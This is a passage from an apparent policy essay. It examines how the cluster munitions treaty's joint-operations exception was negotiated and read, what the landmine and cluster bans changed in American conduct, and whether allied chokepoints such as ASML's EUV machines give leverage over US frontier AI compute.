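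Most of the lobbying was private. Disarmament Insight's *Dublin* (2008), a blog post written at the conference, reported claims that Washington had pressed perhaps 115 countries. That figure was partly gossip, but the lobbying did take place, and by August 2011 WikiLeaks had published 57 American diplomatic cables about the Oslo Process from 24 places, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011). Several European NATO members, Japan, Canada and Australia said in Dublin that omitting a clause on joint operations would be a "deal-breaker".

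In *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, Borrie (2012) suggests that the United States manufactured the concern about joint operations to slow its allies' movement towards a ban. One piece of evidence is that the Irish hosts repeatedly asked Washington for wording it could accept and had apparently received none by 8 May. But Washington probably magnified a real problem, since allied officers did serve in American-led headquarters and their governments had raised the same worry about the landmine ban without getting a clause to address it.

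### Dublin, May 2008

Britain came to Dublin determined to keep the M73, a submunition fired in rockets from attack helicopters. Foreign Office sources called it "non-negotiable" (Sengupta, 2008, *Britain obstructs global ban on use of cluster bombs*). Defence officials were also worried about munitions at American bases in Britain and about British soldiers serving alongside Americans. On 19 May, the day the talks opened, several retired British generals called in *The Times* for Britain to give up its cluster munitions. Two days later, Prime Minister Gordon Brown's office said he had asked the Ministry of Defence to reassess them.

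A Swiss diplomat, Christine Schraner Burgener, led the talks on joint operations in a room with at most 22 people. Military lawyers from Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain dominated the discussion. They agreed to leave the treaty's general ban alone and put the exception in a separate article. Britain also wanted the treaty to let members "host" non-members engaged in banned activities, because it was legally responsible for bases that the Americans controlled in practice, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. Many delegations, which had not been in the room to hear the case for the proposal, saw it as a way out of the treaty.

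The conference's president, the Irish diplomat Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, took over on 27 May and held more than 30 private meetings that afternoon and evening. Britain dropped its demand on hosting that night. The next day Gordon Brown announced that Britain would support "a ban on all cluster bombs, including those currently in service". He overruled defence chiefs' objections, according to the journalist Colin Brown's *UK to scrap cluster bombs as call for world ban renewed* (2008).

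Borrie thinks the British government had in effect decided about a week earlier, once Brown's public involvement had made walking out politically damaging. The Irish already expected to get a treaty with or without Britain, but they wanted Britain in because other allies with stockpiles would find it harder to join if Britain stayed out.

That afternoon the Cluster Munition Coalition, the main alliance of campaign groups, made a last attempt to narrow the clause. The clause's opening words, "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", set the permission for joint operations above every prohibition in the treaty. The campaigners wanted the clause to affect only the ban on assistance, and to begin "Without prejudice to" so that the ban would take precedence. Britain refused, and Canada's chief negotiator, Earl Turcotte, called the existing text a "red line". O'Ceallaigh kept the wording because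 he feared the whole bargain would collapse. The conference accepted the treaty that evening, and 107 governments formally adopted it on 30 May.

### What Article 21 says

The first paragraph requires members to encourage other states to join. The second requires them to tell non-members about their obligations, promote the treaty's norms and make "best efforts to discourage" the use of cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Staying True to the Ban on Cluster Munitions* calls these duties groundbreaking for a weapons treaty. The landmine treaty has nothing comparable, so on paper an American ally that joined took on a new obligation to urge the United States to join and to discourage it from using the weapons.

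The exception is in the third paragraph, under which members and their soldiers "may engage in military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might do things the treaty forbids members to do. O'Ceallaigh added "and operations" in the final draft.

The fourth paragraph limits the exception. Even in a joint operation, a member may not develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, or itself stockpile, transfer or use them. It also may not "expressly request" their use when the choice of munition is "within its exclusive control". That last limit forbids very little. Disarmament Insight pointed out when the text was still a draft that a member could apparently ask for cluster bombs whenever its own forces were not carrying out the attack. In a coalition, the country that owns the aircraft normally has at least a say in what they drop, so its partners would seldom have exclusive control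 over the choice.

### Two readings

Australia, Britain and Canada read the third paragraph as overriding the ban on assistance. They treat the fourth paragraph as a complete list of what stays forbidden, and since it does not mention assistance, they conclude that members may assist. Canada said in 2011 that the list "expressly and fully delineates" the prohibited activities. Britain said its troops could "facilitate operations" in which a partner might use the weapons. Australia's Department of Defence accepted that its personnel could help with planning, intelligence and logistics for an operation that might involve a cluster munition attack.

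Human Rights Watch and the Cluster Munition Coalition read the third paragraph as confirming only that taking part in a joint operation is not in itself a breach. They read the fourth paragraph as a list of examples and hold that the ban on assistance still applies in full. Human Rights Watch argues that otherwise members could choose targets for cluster attacks or even call in the strikes, which would let them "load the gun so long as they did not pull the trigger". It adds that the treaty can't sensibly require members to discourage use in one paragraph and let them encourage it in another.

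The wording and the drafting history favour the allies. "Notwithstanding" normally means that the provision it introduces prevails, and Norway and the campaigners had both tried to replace the word, presumably for that reason. If the third paragraph overrode nothing, the fourth would hardly be needed. But the allied reading gives very little weight to the duty to discourage use. Ireland's position seems the most sensible. Ireland holds that a member cannot deliberately help with an attack while making its best efforts to discourage it, so the exception should cover only unintended or remote help.

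By September 2011 at least 17 members and signatories broadly agreed with the campaigners, according to the Monitor, which does research for them. Eight had taken ambiguous positions, and only Australia, Britain and Canada had openly disagreed. The count makes support for the campaigners' reading look stronger than it was, because those three were among the countries most likely to share a headquarters with Americans, while the 17 included Guatemala and the Holy See, which were less likely to do so.

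The British officer is fairly safe on the allied reading. The US State Department's *U.S.-UK Cluster Munitions Dialogue* (2009), a leaked cable about a meeting that May, reports British officials saying that their law would stop British personnel from firing cluster munitions, even while serving in American units, but would not apply this prohibition to others in the chain of command or in headquarters. The officer could therefore send the aircraft knowing what it carried. On the campaigners' reading, the officer could work in the headquarters but would have to argue against any cluster attack and take no part in planning it. On Ireland's reading, the officer would comply with the ban only if the help was unintended or remote.

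Canada's experience shows that a clause can be applied in ways far from what its drafters intended. Turcotte had defended the text in Dublin, but he resigned from the foreign ministry in 2011 over draft legislation that he thought would let Canada "aid and abet" the use of cluster bombs.

### Bases, ships and transit

Britain had failed to get a right to host cluster munitions written into the treaty, but the United States soon claimed that the treaty contained one. In December 2008 the State Department told Afghanistan that it read "military cooperation and operations" to include moving cluster munitions through a member's territory and storing or even using them there. A June 2008 cable indicates that a senior Japanese official had given the Americans a similar assurance about operations involving American-owned cluster munitions.

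British ministers contradicted each other within a week of the Dublin conference. On 3 June Mark Malloch-Brown, a Foreign Office minister, said that the United States would not be able to keep cluster munitions on British territory after eight years. Two days later Bob Ainsworth, a defence minister, said that the treaty allowed the United States to keep them there, but that Britain would discuss the stocks with Washington. Britain adopted Ainsworth's reading of the treaty but still asked the United States to remove the weapons.

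According to the cable of May 2009, British officials wanted American cluster munitions in permanent storage on British territory removed by 2013. The request did not cover munitions on ships, where the Americans kept most of their stock at Diego Garcia, and the British confirmed that these could stay. Moving them from ship to aircraft, or bringing in new ones, would require a "temporary exception", which Britain would consider operation by operation. A British official suggested not finalising this arrangement until Parliament had dealt with ratification, so that ministers could say they had asked for the weapons' removal without "complicating/muddying the debate" by mentioning exceptions.

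When the cable became public in December 2010, a minister in the new government told the Commons that he had seen no evidence that anyone had misled Parliament (Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2010)). The officials had, at the least, planned to tell Parliament only part of the story. In January 2011 the government said that it had made no arrangements for temporary exceptions, though British law let a minister authorise them (Hansard's *Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010* (2011)).

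The United States removed its stocks from both Britain and Norway in 2010. This was a real result of a request that neither Britain nor Washington thought the treaty required. But Washington gave up little, having told Britain that the munitions were "exceeding operational planning requirements", according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom*.

Germany handled the question by treating American stocks as outside its jurisdiction. In 2024 the US Army confirmed to German television that it stored cluster shells at its depot in Miesau. The broadcaster reported that the army had sent some of them from there across Germany on their way to Ukraine. German officials said they had no knowledge of any transit, but the US Army said German forces received documentation of what the shipments contained. Human Rights Watch (2024) counts at least 35 treaty members that regard transit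 and foreign stockpiling as banned, but their view has little effect if the countries with the American depots do not share it.

The duty to discourage use also met resistance inside NATO. In 2009 Germany suggested that the alliance's governing council recognise that treaty members had asked the alliance not to use cluster munitions, which was roughly what the second paragraph of Article 21 called for. The Americans told the British that the idea was unhelpful, and the British agreed that a council ruling would be unhelpful. Treaty members still repeat the duty, and a paper for their 2026 review conference (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) says they must discourage use, stockpiling and transfer by non-members "in every possible way".

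### What the exception bought and what it cost

The exception in Article 21 helped bring in Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Canada and Australia. Those with stockpiles gave up weapons they had tried to keep, including Britain's M73. Germany finished destroying its stocks in 2015. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the treaty has 112 full members and that none is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2008. Unlike the Korean exception that the United States had sought for landmines, Article 21 did not let any member keep or use the weapon.

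Some of those allies would probably have joined anyway. They had all joined the landmine treaty without such a clause, and Britain abandoned both the M73 and its demand on hosting when Brown decided he wanted a treaty. The conference could not have known this, and Canada's refusal to move looked genuine. Some exception was probably necessary, but one limited to unintended or remote help would have protected the officer in the headquarters just as well. The negotiators might have agreed on that narrower exception if they had argued over it in open session in the first week, when the conference was cutting down the allies' proposed exemptions for particular weapons, instead of in a side room on the last afternoon.

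In return for allied signatures, negotiators accepted a looser rule than the one for landmines. In 2003 Britain had said that its forces could not plan with others to use mines or transport them. Under Article 21, Britain accepted that headquarters staff could do their jobs in an attack with cluster munitions. Washington could also cite the clause when it told allies that storage and transit were lawful. The clause weakened the stigma that Corsi and Rogers had expected a simple, complete ban to create.

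### Telling a workable exception from an empty one

The best way to test an exception is to take a realistic case and ask what the member would still have to refuse. A negotiator who had tried this with the British officer would have seen that "exclusive control" almost never applies in a coalition. The same test would work for an officer who passes targets to an ally's AI-enabled weapon. The exception has left the rule without practical effect if nobody can describe a likely situation in which the remaining prohibition would change what the officer does.

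It also matters whether the exception excuses an ally's conduct or the member's own. A member can't control what an American pilot drops, so it is reasonable not to hold its soldiers responsible for that. But storing the bombs, guarding them and choosing the target are the member's own acts. An exception that covers both will tend to grow, because once the member joins the patron's operations, the patron will ask for help with storing or using the bombs.

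Negotiators should be more suspicious of permanent exceptions than of temporary ones. In Dublin, nearly 60 speakers opposed letting members use their existing cluster munitions for a few more years, and the proposal failed. The exception for joint operations has no end date, yet it received much less scrutiny. Negotiators could have made it expire after ten years unless members renewed it, which would have obliged the allies to explain how they had used it.

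When a treaty attaches a duty to an exception, other members need a way to check compliance. The treaty sets no standard for "best efforts to discourage", so a government can satisfy the duty with a sentence in a speech. The treaty could have required each member to publish the notice it sent to its ally and the instructions it gave its own officers.

Finally, the drafters should require the allies to state how they interpret the clause before the conference adopts it. Delegates in Dublin could see that storage would be a problem, because Britain had asked for a right to host stockpiles and lost. When Britain dropped the demand, the conference could have asked it to state for the record that the remaining text did not allow hosting. If Britain had refused, the other delegations would have known before adopting the text that it might still allow hosting.

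## What the two bans changed in American conduct

The United States joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, but supporters of both hoped to change its behaviour anyway. Four measures show how far they succeeded: declared policy (what a president or the Pentagon says the armed forces may do), use in war, production and stockpiles, and exports. For AI, the equivalents would be a government's stated rules, what its forces deploy, what its developers train, and which models and chips it lets other countries have. Declared policy is the easiest for allies to influence and the easiest for the next president to cancel, so the other three deserve more weight. A change in any of these measures is evidence that a ban had an effect only if it came after the ban and nothing else explains it equally well.

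### Landmines

The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines too early for the treaty to have been the cause. It had exported more than 5.6 million of them to 38 countries between 1969 and 1992. President George H. W. Bush signed an export moratorium on 23 October 1992, almost four years before Canada invited governments to sign a ban. President Bill Clinton declared the export ban permanent in January 1997, according to Human Rights Watch, and Congress kept renewing the moratorium.

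Recorded American use of anti-personnel mines also fell before the treaty. American forces used 117,634 of them in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991. Landmine Monitor's *United States* records only one used since, by special operations troops waiting for a helicopter in Afghanistan in 2002.

The end of American production fits the treaty's dates better. The United States made its last anti-personnel mines in 1997, the year of the Ottawa signing. Its stockpile fell from about 10.4 million in 2002 to just over 3 million in 2014, and was still about 3 million in 2022. Allies that had joined the treaty were slow to clear American mines from their territory. Human Rights Watch (2001) counted 1.7 million of them in twelve foreign countries, five of which were members of the treaty. The batteries in the remaining mines are running down, so all of the mines should be unusable by the early 2030s.

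Declared policy moved towards the treaty under Democratic presidents and away from it under Republicans. Clinton set 2006 as the goal for joining, and George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004. In June 2014 Barack Obama's administration announced at a treaty conference in Mozambique that it would not make or acquire any more anti-personnel mines, as Just Security reported, and that September it limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. In January 2020 Donald Trump's administration again allowed production and use in future conflicts, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, but it never acquired any new mines.

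Joe Biden restored most of Obama's policy on 21 June 2022, and his decision is the best evidence that the treaty itself shaped American thinking. Officials announced the policy at a treaty meeting in Geneva and promised, in the treaty's own words, not to "assist, encourage, or induce" others to do what the treaty forbids. The policy also covered the "smart" mines that Washington had tried to protect in the 1990s. Australia, Britain, Germany and Norway were among the treaty members that welcomed it. But Landmine Monitor attributes the change to years of pressure from private groups and members of Congress, including a 2021 letter from Senator Patrick Leahy and 20 colleagues. It mentions allied governments mostly for welcoming the policy afterwards.

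Biden's policy lasted about three and a half years. In a Pentagon memo of 2 December 2025 (Department of War, 2025), Pete Hegseth announced that Trump had rescinded it. His interim rules set no geographic limits and let regional commanders approve the use of mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup feature that disables it. Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days and expected it to stop the destruction of working mines.

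These rules are close to Clinton's policy of May 1996, which gave up "dumb" mines outside Korea and kept smart ones. The main difference is that American forces may no longer use dumb mines in Korea either. One memo removed almost everything the treaty had added to declared policy.

American forces then appeared to use landmines for the first time in more than twenty years. In March 2026, photographs from a village near Shiraz, in Iran, showed anti-tank mines from Gator, the mixed system that Washington had tried to exempt at Oslo. The United States was the only party to the war known to have it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). The landmine treaty does not ban anti-tank mines, but it does ban the 22 anti-personnel mines that a standard Gator bomb also carries. None of those appeared in the photographs. The Aviationist's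 *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) suggests that the Americans may have removed them to reduce the harm to civilians. If so, the stigma still had some effect three months after Hegseth's memo. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, declined to comment. In April, Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth whether his forces had dropped anti-personnel mines too, in *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026).

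### Cluster munitions

The United States conceded much less on cluster munitions. The Pentagon issued a policy on them on 19 June 2008, about three weeks after the Dublin conference adopted the ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), the policy called cluster munitions "legitimate weapons with clear military utility", but required that any used after 2018 leave less than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. The timing suggests that the Oslo Process sped up the policy, if only because Washington needed an alternative to offer its allies. Stephen Mull of the State Department had said during the conference that the United States preferred "technological fixes".

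The Pentagon abandoned the deadline on 30 November 2017, thirteen months before it would have taken effect. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan allowed commanders to use the older munitions in extreme situations and to keep them, with no set end date, until enough better ones were available. His memo cited new threats and several years of underspending on replacements, and he later argued that the United States needed the existing arsenal for a possible war with North Korea.

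American forces used cluster munitions heavily until shortly before the treaty. They dropped 1,228 cluster bombs in Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002, and American and British forces used almost 13,000 cluster munitions in the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Mull said in May 2008 that the United States had not used any since that invasion, so this pause also began before the ban. The pause did not hold completely after the ban. In 2010 Amnesty International published photographs of what appeared to be American submunitions from a strike in Yemen the previous December. Researchers for the Cluster Munition Monitor, the campaigners' annual report, also heard allegations that Israel, the United States or both had used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026, but could not verify them, according to The National (2026).

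For a while, American decisions about production seemed consistent with the ban. In December 2008, the month governments signed it, the Army decided to stop buying a rocket warhead whose submunitions failed up to 5 per cent of the time, and it later bought alternative warheads. But in September 2025 the Pentagon contracted to buy new cluster shells from an Israeli state-owned manufacturer, in a deal worth at least $210 million according to media reports cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). Israel had said in 2020 that its last known producer had stopped. Mines Action Canada reports that Israeli production resumed under the American contract, and that the Monitor found evidence that the United States itself intends to resume making cluster munitions.

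Congress imposed the strictest limit, which applied to exports. A spending law of December 2009 prohibited transferring cluster munitions that leave more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. It also required recipients to agree not to use the weapons where civilians are known to be present. Later spending laws repeated the rule.

### Shells and mines for Ukraine

Ukraine asked for American cluster munitions in the second half of 2022. Biden approved the first transfer on 7 July 2023, when the United States and other suppliers were running short of ordinary artillery shells. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the cluster shells as a stopgap until production of ordinary ones caught up. The administration bypassed Congress's 1 per cent rule using a section of the Foreign Assistance Act that lets a president waive such restrictions. By October 2024 it had announced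 at least seven transfers, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*.

Biden waited longer to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that he announced the first transfer in November 2024 as a "limited exception" to American policy. The United States had not exported any for 32 years. Ukraine had never joined the cluster munitions ban, but it belonged to the landmine treaty, so Washington was helping a member break its obligations.

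These delays are some of the better evidence for stigma, because Ukraine wanted the weapons and the United States had them in storage, but the evidence is still weak. Biden was also slow to send tanks and long-range missiles, which no treaty had stigmatised, because he worried about provoking Russia. And both delays ended in transfers.

One exception also made the next easier to justify. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress it was prepared to let Türkiye pass American-made cluster munitions to Ukraine. The package included 47,000 artillery shells containing nearly 8.5 million submunitions, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The department noted in its letter that Ukraine already had munitions of essentially the same type.

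### Other reasons for restraint

Mines are most useful to an army holding ground, especially if it is outnumbered. In his memo, Hegseth argues that they protect defending forces and channel attackers into places where American firepower can destroy them. After 1991 American forces mostly attacked or patrolled, and mines would often have hindered them. So the long gap in use doesn't show that American commanders wanted mines and did without them. In late 2025, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association still saw no threat to the United States against which mines were useful on balance, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

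Cluster munitions had practical drawbacks too. In Afghanistan, some American submunitions were the same colour and size as the food packets American aircraft were dropping. The Congressional Research Service says many people believe this confusion played a major role in the decision to suspend the use of cluster munitions there. The treaty banning them played no part in that decision, because nobody had proposed it yet.

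New weapons are a less convincing rival explanation because they were probably in part an effect of the mine ban. Over more than twenty years, the United States spent over $2 billion on systems that could replace anti-personnel mines, including Spider, a munition that a soldier sets off by remote control. The treaty permits such weapons. The Pentagon would have had less reason to spend so much on substitutes if it had felt free to keep using the mines.

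The influence of Congress is harder to separate from that of the treaties. Leahy wrote the policy against mine exports before the Ottawa Process existed, took part in the 1997 negotiations, and was still pressing Biden in 2021. The treaty gave him and his colleagues a standard to hold presidents to, and its member states could praise each step toward it. Nobody can say exactly how much Congress or the treaties contributed, but the allies had much more effect where American legislators were on their side, as Keohane's account of small allies would suggest.

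### Can stigma restrain a state that never joined?

Richard Price argued in a 1998 article, *Reversing the Gun Sights*, that campaigners had tied the case against mines to an older rule that weapons must distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Once enough governments accepted the connection, those that wanted to keep mines had to justify themselves. Adam Bower extended the argument in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), claiming that a treaty can change what counts as acceptable conduct even if the strongest states stay out. He argued that those states then begin to adjust their policies and explain their departures in the treaty's terms.

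Much of the American record on mines fits this. The United States abstained every year from 1998 to 2021 on the UN resolution promoting the treaty, rather than voting against it. It began attending treaty meetings as an observer in 2009. It publicly accounted for a single mine used in Afghanistan, which would be unusual for an ordinary weapon. In 2022 officials called Biden's policy "a sharp contrast to Russia's actions in Ukraine", so they evidently expected some credit for it.

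Sceptics can cite a 1996 article in which George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. This argument applies even more strongly to a state that has not joined a treaty and can choose which parts to follow. The United States followed the rules on exporting and using mines when it had no pressing need to do otherwise and set them aside for Ukraine. Hegseth's memo cites American duties under the weaker 1996 rules on mines and does not mention the Ottawa treaty.

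Price and Bower's side can fairly reply that a government that makes excuses for breaking a norm still recognises it. Biden called his transfer of mines a limited exception, and even Hegseth argued that self-destructing mines reduce the risk to civilians. But Washington made the same argument for these mines before the treaty existed, so Hegseth's argument is hardly a sign of the treaty's influence.

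The sceptics are mostly right about cluster munitions. UN News (2025) reports that none of the ten countries that used them in the treaty's first 15 years was a member, nor were any of the 17 remaining producers. The ban seems to have affected its members far more than anyone else. The stigma against mines probably did restrain the United States, especially in production. Even Trump's first administration, which had allowed itself to produce mines, did not do so. But the stigma was too weak to prevent a change in American conduct during a war in which officials thought mines would help.

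### The allies who left

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions ban, which no other Baltic state had joined, and 47 countries condemned the decision. Its government had argued that a state preparing to defend itself against Russia should not rule out an effective weapon. In September 2026 Human Rights Watch reported that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all non-members, had used cluster munitions in the previous year or so.

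The landmine treaty lost more members. In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it, and Finland's Prime Minister followed in April. All five governments cited the threat from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia has never joined the treaty and has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine, which the five governments took as a warning about fighting under a restriction the enemy does not share. The Baltic states were out by the end of December 2025 and Finland soon afterwards. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Poland's exit took effect on 20 February 2026, and 162 members remained that December.

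At their annual meeting in December 2025, the treaty's members expressed "regret" over the departures. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. The members were firmer with Ukraine, which had announced in July that it was suspending the treaty during the war. They replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

The difference follows from the withdrawal clause, which Clinton had tried to loosen at Oslo. A country still at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, when it matters most, but the clause also gives a government that expects an invasion a strong reason to leave while still at peace, as the five did. A fixed minimum term, or a duty to consult other members before giving notice, might have slowed their exit, but some might then never have joined. Finland, for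 example, had refused to sign in 1997 and joined only in 2012.

The joint recommendation came nine months before Hegseth's memo, so the five were not copying him. Biden's transfers to Ukraine may have encouraged them somewhat, but Russia's invasion explains both the transfers and the departures well enough. The departures still make it harder for the other allies to press Washington. In 2020 the United States was the only NATO member outside the treaty, as Amnesty International USA noted. By late February 2026 there were six, and an American official facing complaints from Norway or Canada could point out that Poland was outside it too.

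Danger alone does not explain which countries leave. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in both treaties. It led the process that banned cluster munitions and hosted the final talks on mines, so leaving would do it more political damage than it did Estonia. Most of the landmine treaty's 162 remaining members have no present wish to use mines, so their continued membership is weak evidence of what they would do if a neighbour massed an army on the border.

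The threat has also made mines more common. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and attributes the toll to new use, production and acquisition. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

The treaty's physical effects are proving harder to reverse than its political ones. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. A government can withdraw with six months' notice, but withdrawing doesn't restore its stockpile. Poland has talked of stockpiling up to a million mines on its border, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, but it will have to make or buy them first.

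## What frontier AI needs from allied countries

American companies design the best AI chips but rely on a handful of other countries, most of them American allies, to make them. The designers often have no alternative suppliers, which gives these allies something to withhold. The allies that wanted landmines and cluster bombs banned had no such leverage, because the United States could make these weapons itself. Similarly, Australia's uranium ban hardly troubled France in the 1980s because France could buy uranium elsewhere.

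Supplying what frontier AI needs gives an allied country leverage only if its government can stop the supply and bear the consequences for longer than Washington can.

### From Dutch machines to Korean memory

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths of light, and the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Chatham House calls this a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Dutch.

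The machines also depend on German and American suppliers. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines steer it with extremely smooth mirrors made by Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser that turns droplets of tin into plasma that emits this light. The light sources come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, and American national laboratories did some of the original research. ASML began work on EUV in the late 1990s, and chipmakers started using it for mass production only around 2019. A new rival would know that the method works but would probably still need about ten years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip.

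Japan dominates the next step, which is applying and developing a coating called photoresist. Tokyo Electron makes roughly nine-tenths of the machines that do this, and Japanese companies make about the same share of the photoresist. A chipmaker needs a year or two to approve a new photoresist, and longer to replace the machines. The machines contain some American parts, but the photoresist probably contains little that Washington could cut off.

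Japan has already tried to use this advantage, with discouraging results. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on sales of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. Korean factories kept running by using their stocks, buying some photoresist through Belgium and paying local firms to develop substitutes, while Japanese suppliers lost business. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023. The United States would start from a better position than Korea did, because Lam Research in California already sells an alternative to liquid photoresist.

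Most of the chips come from Taiwan. TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, had about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 and made nearly all the leading American AI chips. It announced an advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024, so even the most experienced contract chipmaker needed more than four years to move a small part of its output.

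Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, but few governments depend more on American help, so it is very unlikely to refuse Washington anything important. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington also claims control over goods made abroad with American tools or software, including those from Taiwan's factories. When Washington applied the rule to Huawei, one of TSMC's largest customers, in May 2020, TSMC stopped taking its orders and made its last shipments to the company within four months.

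South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that is stacked next to AI chips and supplies data fast enough to keep the chips from sitting idle. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, had about four-fifths of this market in 2025, and Micron, an American company, had the rest. Because an American supplier already exists, Korea is the easiest of the four countries to replace, though a new memory factory still takes several years. The United States can also easily punish Korea, because both Korean companies have large factories in China that need American permission to bring in American equipment. Washington withdrew their standing permission in August 2025 and then approved shipments for one year at a time.

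### If ASML stopped delivering

ASML is the hardest supplier to replace, so it makes the best test case. Suppose the Dutch government banned deliveries of new EUV machines from 1 January 2027 but let ASML keep servicing those already installed. The ban would have to be worldwide, because a ban on shipments to the United States alone would not affect the factories in Taiwan and Korea that make most of the chips and memory for American AI.

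ASML sold about 300 EUV machines between 2018 and 2025. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard type at around 65 in 2026. It planned to add 30 per cent in 2027 and was studying another 30 per cent for 2028. Chipmakers would therefore have about 365 machines at the end of 2026. The ban would hold them at that number, when they would otherwise have about 450 a year later and, if the second increase went ahead, 560 the year after that.

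American developers would notice nothing at first, because they would keep all the chips they had. Chipmakers need around six months to install and test a new machine. A wafer then spends three or four months in the factory, and packaging the chips and getting them running in a data centre takes a few more months. The first missing machines would therefore reduce the supply of new compute in early 2028. Chipmakers would have about 19 per cent fewer EUV machines than planned at the end of 2027 and about 35 per cent fewer at the end of 2028. About a year after each date, the supply of new chips to data centres would fall short by roughly the same percentage.

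Stocks of finished chips would not help for long. In *ASML Holding NV* (Fouquet and Dassen, 2026), the transcript of an October results interview, ASML's chief executive said customers expected to be short of supply until at least 2028. But the same interview describes upgrades that quickly raise the output of machines already in place. If upgrades raised the output of all 365 installed machines by a tenth, the gain would equal the output of about 37 new machines, or five months of planned deliveries in 2027. A serious ban would therefore have to cover upgrades as well as new machines.

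AI developers could also outbid the makers of phones and laptops for EUV capacity. Suppose AI took a third of that capacity at the start of 2028 and needed 50 per cent more each year. Even with no new machines, its share could grow to half by the start of 2029 and three-quarters by the start of 2030, and AI would use all of the capacity only later that year. Better chip designs would get more compute from the same wafers. American compute growth could therefore start to slow at any time from early 2028 to 2030, depending mostly on how much AI companies were willing to pay.

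The Dutch would suffer much sooner. EUV machines sold for an average of about €240 million each in 2025. At that price, the ban would cost ASML about €5 billion in sales every quarter of 2027, or €20 billion before the shortage reached any American data centre. ASML's total sales in the third quarter of 2026 were €11.7 billion, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. Some of the lost sales would only be delayed, since customers with no other supplier would still want their machines when the ban ended.

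Stopping service as well would hurt chipmakers within months, because the machines constantly need parts and engineers. It would cost ASML over €3 billion more each quarter and harm everyone who uses advanced chips, including the Dutch. In either case, Washington could respond immediately by blocking shipments of the light sources from San Diego, which would leave ASML unable to sell new EUV machines to anyone.

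### How the Dutch chokepoint served Washington

The Dutch government has stopped ASML's deliveries before, but only to China and mostly at American urging. In 2018 SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine, and the Dutch issued an export licence. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US rules allowed them to block it if American parts made up more than a quarter of the machine's value, but an audit found that they did not.

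Washington therefore had to persuade the Dutch. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. One official also reportedly reminded Dutch diplomats that ASML's machines could not run without American components. The Dutch did not renew the licence, which had just expired, and ASML never delivered the machine. Cost was the wrong thing for the audit to measure, because a lithography machine cannot work without its light source, however little that part costs.

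In October 2022 the United States barred its own toolmakers from supplying China's advanced chip factories. Those companies then complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could take their business. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to introduce similar controls. From that September the Dutch toolmaker ASML needed a government licence to export the most advanced of its older, deep ultraviolet machines. The United States wanted broader controls, and in October it claimed authority over exports of two further ASML models to certain Chinese factories, however few American parts the machines contained. At the end of the year the Dutch government partly revoked a licence it had granted.

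The Netherlands did get something back. In September 2024 it took over licensing of the two disputed models, and that December Washington exempted Dutch and Japanese companies from a new extension of its foreign direct product rule because their governments had their own controls. These were modest gains for a government that had originally controlled its own company's exports. Its losses were also modest, because Chinese chipmakers bought huge numbers of older machines while they could. ASML still expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, according to *ASML Holding NV*.

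These episodes show that the Dutch government can halt a shipment and that ASML will obey, but they are poor evidence that the government could halt one to Taiwan or Arizona. In 2019 the United States did not openly press its threat to withhold American parts, because it and the Dutch government wanted roughly the same thing.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco accord

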